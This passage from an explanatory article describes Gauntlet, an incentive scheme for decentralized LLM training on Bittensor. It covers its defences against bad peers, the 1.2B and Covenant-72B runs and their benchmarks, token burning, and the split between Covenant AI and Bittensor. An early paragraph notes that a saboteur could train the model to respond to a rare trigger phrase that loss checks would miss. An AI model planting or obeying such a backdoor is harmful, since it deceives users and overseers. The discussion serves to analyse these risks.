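For the 72-billion-parameter run, Lidin and colleagues scaled contributions relative to their median length. If five updates had lengths of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1,000, the median would be 1.1 and the mean about 201. A single huge update barely affects the median, so an attacker who submits one can't inflate the standard used to scale everyone's updates. The size of the combined update also matters more in this run because no sign step caps it.

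Lidin and colleagues concede two remaining risks. One is that a harmful update may enter the model before the validator can downgrade the peer that sent it. Their example is an extremely large update, which normalization should contain. But a peer could also build up a good rating and then start sending harmful updates of normal size. If the validator tested 5 of 250 peers at random each round, this peer would have an even chance of going 34 rounds, or 48 minutes, without a loss test. Its update would count for a fifteenth of the total in every round, and one bad test might not be enough to remove it.

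The other risk is harm that does not show up in the scores. A saboteur could, for example, train the model to respond in a particular way to a rare phrase that a small random sample of text would almost never contain.

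## What the simulation and the live runs showed

### A simulation with three peers

Lidin and colleagues tested the LossRating in a simulation with three peers. A baseline peer trained on 400,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per round, and a second peer trained on 800,000. The third paused for three rounds early on, then kept training on its outdated copy of the model, so it stayed three steps behind. Although the LossScores were noisy, the rating of the peer with twice the data quickly rose above the baseline peer's, and the rating of the delayed peer quickly fell.

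The late peer's result is the more useful of the two because a peer only three steps behind could pass the SyncScore check, but the simulation suggests that the rating would still catch it.

But doubling the data is a large advantage, and the simulation doesn't show whether the ratings could separate hundreds of peers who differ by a few percent and rarely appear in the same test. It also covers only the LossRating. None of the three peers copied another peer, sabotaged the model or registered twice, so the simulation provides no evidence about the assigned-data score or the payment formula.

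### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

The first live run lasted 20,000 rounds of 84 seconds each, or about 19 days. The peers trained on FineWebEdu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. Lidin and colleagues gave them a basic training program that processed about 400,000 tokens per round. Peers could modify the program, and a single Nvidia H100 GPU could process more tokens than that in a round.

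For comparison, Lidin and colleagues trained a model with AdamW, a standard optimizer for centralized training. They used 15 workers, the same number as the Top-G, and each worker processed 400,000 tokens per round. They also list published results for a model trained with DeMo, the compression method used in the live run. All three benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. HellaSwag covers plausible continuations of a text, PIQA covers everyday physical reasoning, and ARC-Easy covers school science.

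| Model | Training tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet run | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0% | 71.4% | 59.2% |
| AdamW | 120 billion | 51.0% | 71.9% | 58.9% |
| DeMo | 100 billion | 48.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |

The Gauntlet and AdamW models are effectively tied. PIQA and ARC-Easy have only about 2,000 questions each, so chance can easily move a score by a point. The lead over DeMo is larger but harder to interpret, because the DeMo model was trained on a different dataset.

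Lidin and colleagues describe their model as competitive "on a per-iteration basis". An iteration is one round, so they are claiming that the two models were about equally good after 20,000 rounds each, regardless of how much text or computing each round took. The 15 AdamW workers each processed 400,000 tokens per round, for a total of 120 billion over the run. Nobody measured how many tokens the Gauntlet peers processed. If they processed 200 billion, each contributing peer averaged 667,000 tokens per round, and the Gauntlet run needed two thirds more text than the AdamW run to reach the same scores. If they processed 100 billion, the Gauntlet run needed less text than the AdamW run.

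The per-iteration comparison also leaves out the compute used by peers outside the Top-G. If all 250 registered peers had trained at the default rate, the run would have used nearly 17 times as much compute as the baseline. The real figure was probably much lower, since many registered peers may have been idle.

During the first half of the run, the loss fell faster than in the AdamW baseline. Lidin and colleagues think the payments encouraged peers to process more data or to tune their settings for immediate improvement. Immediate improvement isn't always good for the final model. Lowering the learning rate early, for example, often produces a quick drop in loss but slows later progress, and the LossScore rewards only the quick drop. The early lead, whatever its cause, didn't produce clearly better benchmark scores at the end.

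The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparable run without Gauntlet. The team could have chosen 15 updates at random from the same pool of peers, or planted known saboteurs and copiers among them. The AdamW comparison doesn't isolate Gauntlet's effect because the optimizer, the amount of data and the honesty of the participants also differ. If nearly all the peers were honest, simple averaging might have worked just as well. Lidin and colleagues also don't report how the pay was distributed, so it is unclear whether the most useful peers earned the most. Still, the run showed that strangers paid under these rules could train a model that performed normally for its size.

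### Covenant-72B

The next major test, a 72-billion-parameter run, was 60 times larger. By then Templar had grown into a company called Covenant AI, which ran several Bittensor subnets. The run launched on September 12, 2025, according to *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from the company. The paper on the finished model, Covenant-72B, followed in March 2026.

The run replaced DeMo with SparseLoCo, an optimizer designed to send very little data. A peer divides the change in its parameters into blocks of 4,096 numbers. It keeps the 64 largest numbers in each block, rounds each to 2 bits, and uses 12 more bits to record its position. A block then takes 896 bits (64 × 14) instead of 131,072 (4,096 × 32), which is the 146-fold compression Lidin and colleagues report. The peer stores what it left out and adds 95% of it to its next update. Epoch AI describes this technique, called error feedback,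 as a common way to limit the damage from compression.

With 20 peers, communication took an average of 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of training, so the GPUs were training 94.5% of the time, compared with 82.1% for INTELLECT-1, the earlier 10-billion-parameter run with approved participants. Lidin and colleagues report the 70 seconds for connections of at most 500 megabits per second down and 110 up, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the files. At 896 bits per block, an update to the whole model is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 megabits per second would take 145 seconds, and downloading 19 others at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. Perhaps the limits applied to each GPU instead of each peer, but the paper doesn't say so.

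The finished model had trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues compared it with two models that other teams had trained in data centers:

| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 (65B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8% | 57.4% | 53.8% |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9% | 79.6% | 76.0% |
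| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| PIQA | 81.6% | 82.6% | 82.5% |
| WinoGrande | 75.9% | 80.4% | 76.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |

Covenant-72B beat LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven benchmarks and K2 on three, with less training text than either. Its best-known result is its lead on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. That lead came from a short final phase, in which the organizers trained the model on 14.2 billion tokens of selected material, including instructions, code and mathematics. This was about 1.3% of the total training text, and it raised the score from 62.5%, which was below both rivals, to 67.1%. The lead is therefore due more to the organizers' choice of text than to how they scored and paid peers. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparisons aren't fully controlled, and suspect that differences in data and training methods explain most of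 the gaps.

Covenant-72B scored far higher on MMLU than earlier models trained over the internet. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Psyche Consilience scored 24.2%, about what random guessing would get. But both were much smaller than Covenant-72B.

The data-center models were also old. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and the K2 paper came out in January 2025. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026. He estimated that the run used about 160 chips, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for the leading models. The run showed that Gauntlet could operate at a much larger scale than before, though still a small one by the standards of commercial AI.

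### Who could take part

Registration for the 72-billion-parameter run was open, but Covenant AI said participants needed at least eight B200 GPUs, or equivalent hardware, to be competitive. A single H100 had been enough in the earlier run. Few individuals own a server with eight B200s or can afford to rent one.

Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 distinct peer IDs over the whole run. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an ID can pass from one owner to another. But one operator can also hold several IDs, so there could have been fewer than 70 independent participants.

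On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates each round, and 16.9 of those updates entered the model. The cap was 20, so some places stayed empty even though the average number of submissions was enough to fill them. Lidin and colleagues explain that Gauntlet rejected some updates because they failed checks or seemed low quality. This is better evidence of active filtering than anything published about the first run, but it doesn't show how often the rejected updates were actually bad.

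Participation also fell short of the plan, which meant training would take longer to reach its target, so the organizers held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps partway through. Later, when the loss stopped improving, they reduced the size of the shared update by 35%. Although peers supplied the computing power, a central team still monitored and adjusted the run.

Covenant AI reported that the model's size caused problems for the validator that supplied the checkpoints, such as running out of memory, which could make peers lose synchronization with the shared model. Peers also sometimes uploaded outside the permitted window. Covenant AI improved the validator software and revised the reward rules to reduce these problems, but didn't publish the new rules in its progress report. Under the original rules, a peer that lost synchronization because of a validator failure would have lost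 part of its assigned-data score.

Covenant AI said it could usually detect when peers learned to process text faster, and it responded by shortening their processing windows. This made the run more efficient and the token estimates more reliable. Faster peers could still outdo slower ones, but they had less opportunity to raise their ratings by training on extra text, a behavior Gauntlet was meant to reward.

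Covenant AI later said, according to TAO Daily, that token prices and the cost of B200 GPUs had left peers little room to optimize, and that performance was no longer improving as it had during smaller runs. The team planned to turn more parts of the training system into competitions.

### Burned emissions and a coding contest

Gauntlet divided only part of the tokens available to peers. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* reports that during the 72-billion-parameter run, the subnet burned (destroyed) half of them instead of paying them out. If the subnet otherwise followed Bittensor's defaults, the total at each payout would have fallen from 147.6 tokens to 73.8, and a peer with a 5% share would have received 3.7 tokens instead of 7.4 for the same score.

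After the run, the subnet switched to Crusades, a contest to write faster training code. Participants submitted programs, and validators ran them on standard hardware, typically four A100 GPUs. They measured how much of the chips' theoretical computing power went into useful training. Validators no longer had to trust a stranger's hardware, but the contest rewarded fast code instead of improvements to a shared model.

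The contest burned 95% of the miners' tokens, or all of them if the organizers detected cheating. The winner took the remaining 5%, worth roughly $5,000 a day. The subnet's leadership said this avoided paying people for idle computers between training runs. It also limited how many new tokens recipients could sell.

### The break with Bittensor

Covenant AI left Bittensor on April 9, 2026, in a dispute between two of the Gauntlet paper's authors, Sam Dare and Jacob Steeves. They had earlier appeared together to discuss Covenant-72B, according to TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF*.

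Dare alleged that Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that approves network upgrades, and that he made changes without consulting others. The alleged suspension of emissions would have eliminated the team's income, according to Unchained. Dare also said Steeves had removed the team's power to moderate its community channels, deprecated its infrastructure, and sold large numbers of tokens at moments of conflict to put pressure on the company, according to The Block.

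In his denial the next day, Steeves said he had no privileges beyond those of other token holders. According to The Block, he said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's three subnets because they weren't running and were burning nearly all their emissions. He said the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He acknowledged temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and said he didn't know what the complaint about infrastructure meant. He did not respond to the broader claim that he controlled Bittensor's governance.

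The two accounts overlap more than their language suggests. Steeves agreed that he had sold subnet tokens, and said the sales changed emissions as any other trade would. A large holder can therefore reduce a subnet's emissions without any special power to suspend them. Covenant AI's side presented the burning as a deliberate part of Crusades, while Steeves took it as a sign that the subnets were inactive.

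Dare himself sold about 37,000 TAO, Bittensor's main token, worth roughly $10.2 million, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*. TAO's price fell 15% within two hours of the announcement. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* describes a community divided over whether Dare was a whistleblower or an insider cashing out. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* reports wider concern that startups might use emissions to build their products and then leave.

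The dispute exposed a risk to peers that better scoring could not remove, because Gauntlet sets only each peer's share of the tokens, not their number or price. The subnet's operators can burn tokens, large holders can sell, and the network's schedule can reduce the supply of new tokens, as it did in December 2025, when the issue of new TAO halved (Weiss, 2025). Peers must pay for their GPUs, usually in ordinary money, so an honest peer with an excellent rating can lose money and quit. An organizer could remove much of this risk by applying Gauntlet's shares to a fixed budget in dollars, but peers would then have to trust whoever held the money.

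### What replaced Gauntlet

Steeves launched a replacement on the same subnet four days after Covenant AI left. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* quotes him as saying that he wrote the original Templar mechanism, and that it was "limited and won't work" because it forced everyone to use the same hardware. Gauntlet's formulas don't require particular hardware, and the completion of Covenant-72B is evidence against his claim that the mechanism won't work. But his complaint about hardware does fit that run, where peers needed very similar servers and had little room to innovate.

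The new system, Teutonic, is a contest between whole models. Participants train the current best model further, by any method they like, and submit the result as a challenger. The validator tests both models on the same text, and the challenger wins only if its improvement exceeds a minimum with high statistical confidence. This makes a lucky win much less likely than in Gauntlet, where peers may be tested on different text samples. The drawback is that only the winner's work is kept, so the contest doesn't combine the computing power of many peers in each update.

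Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a contest that ran from June 2 to August 10, 2026, with 2,163 comparisons and 203 new leaders. The best model scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B, though it had only 8.6 billion parameters, less than an eighth as many. This doesn't show that Teutonic has the better payment rule, because the models had different designs and participants could choose their own training text, with no documented check for benchmark questions in it.

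Gauntlet appears to be out of use as of December 2026, with no publicly known deployment since Covenant AI's departure. BlockEden.xyz reported that community members restarted the company's subnets from open-source code, but Subnet 3 later ran Teutonic. Dare said his team would continue its work outside Bittensor. Some people connected with Templar moved to OpenAgents, which planned a distributed training run with payments in bitcoin. Its announcement, *OAPN #3*, does not mention Gauntlet.
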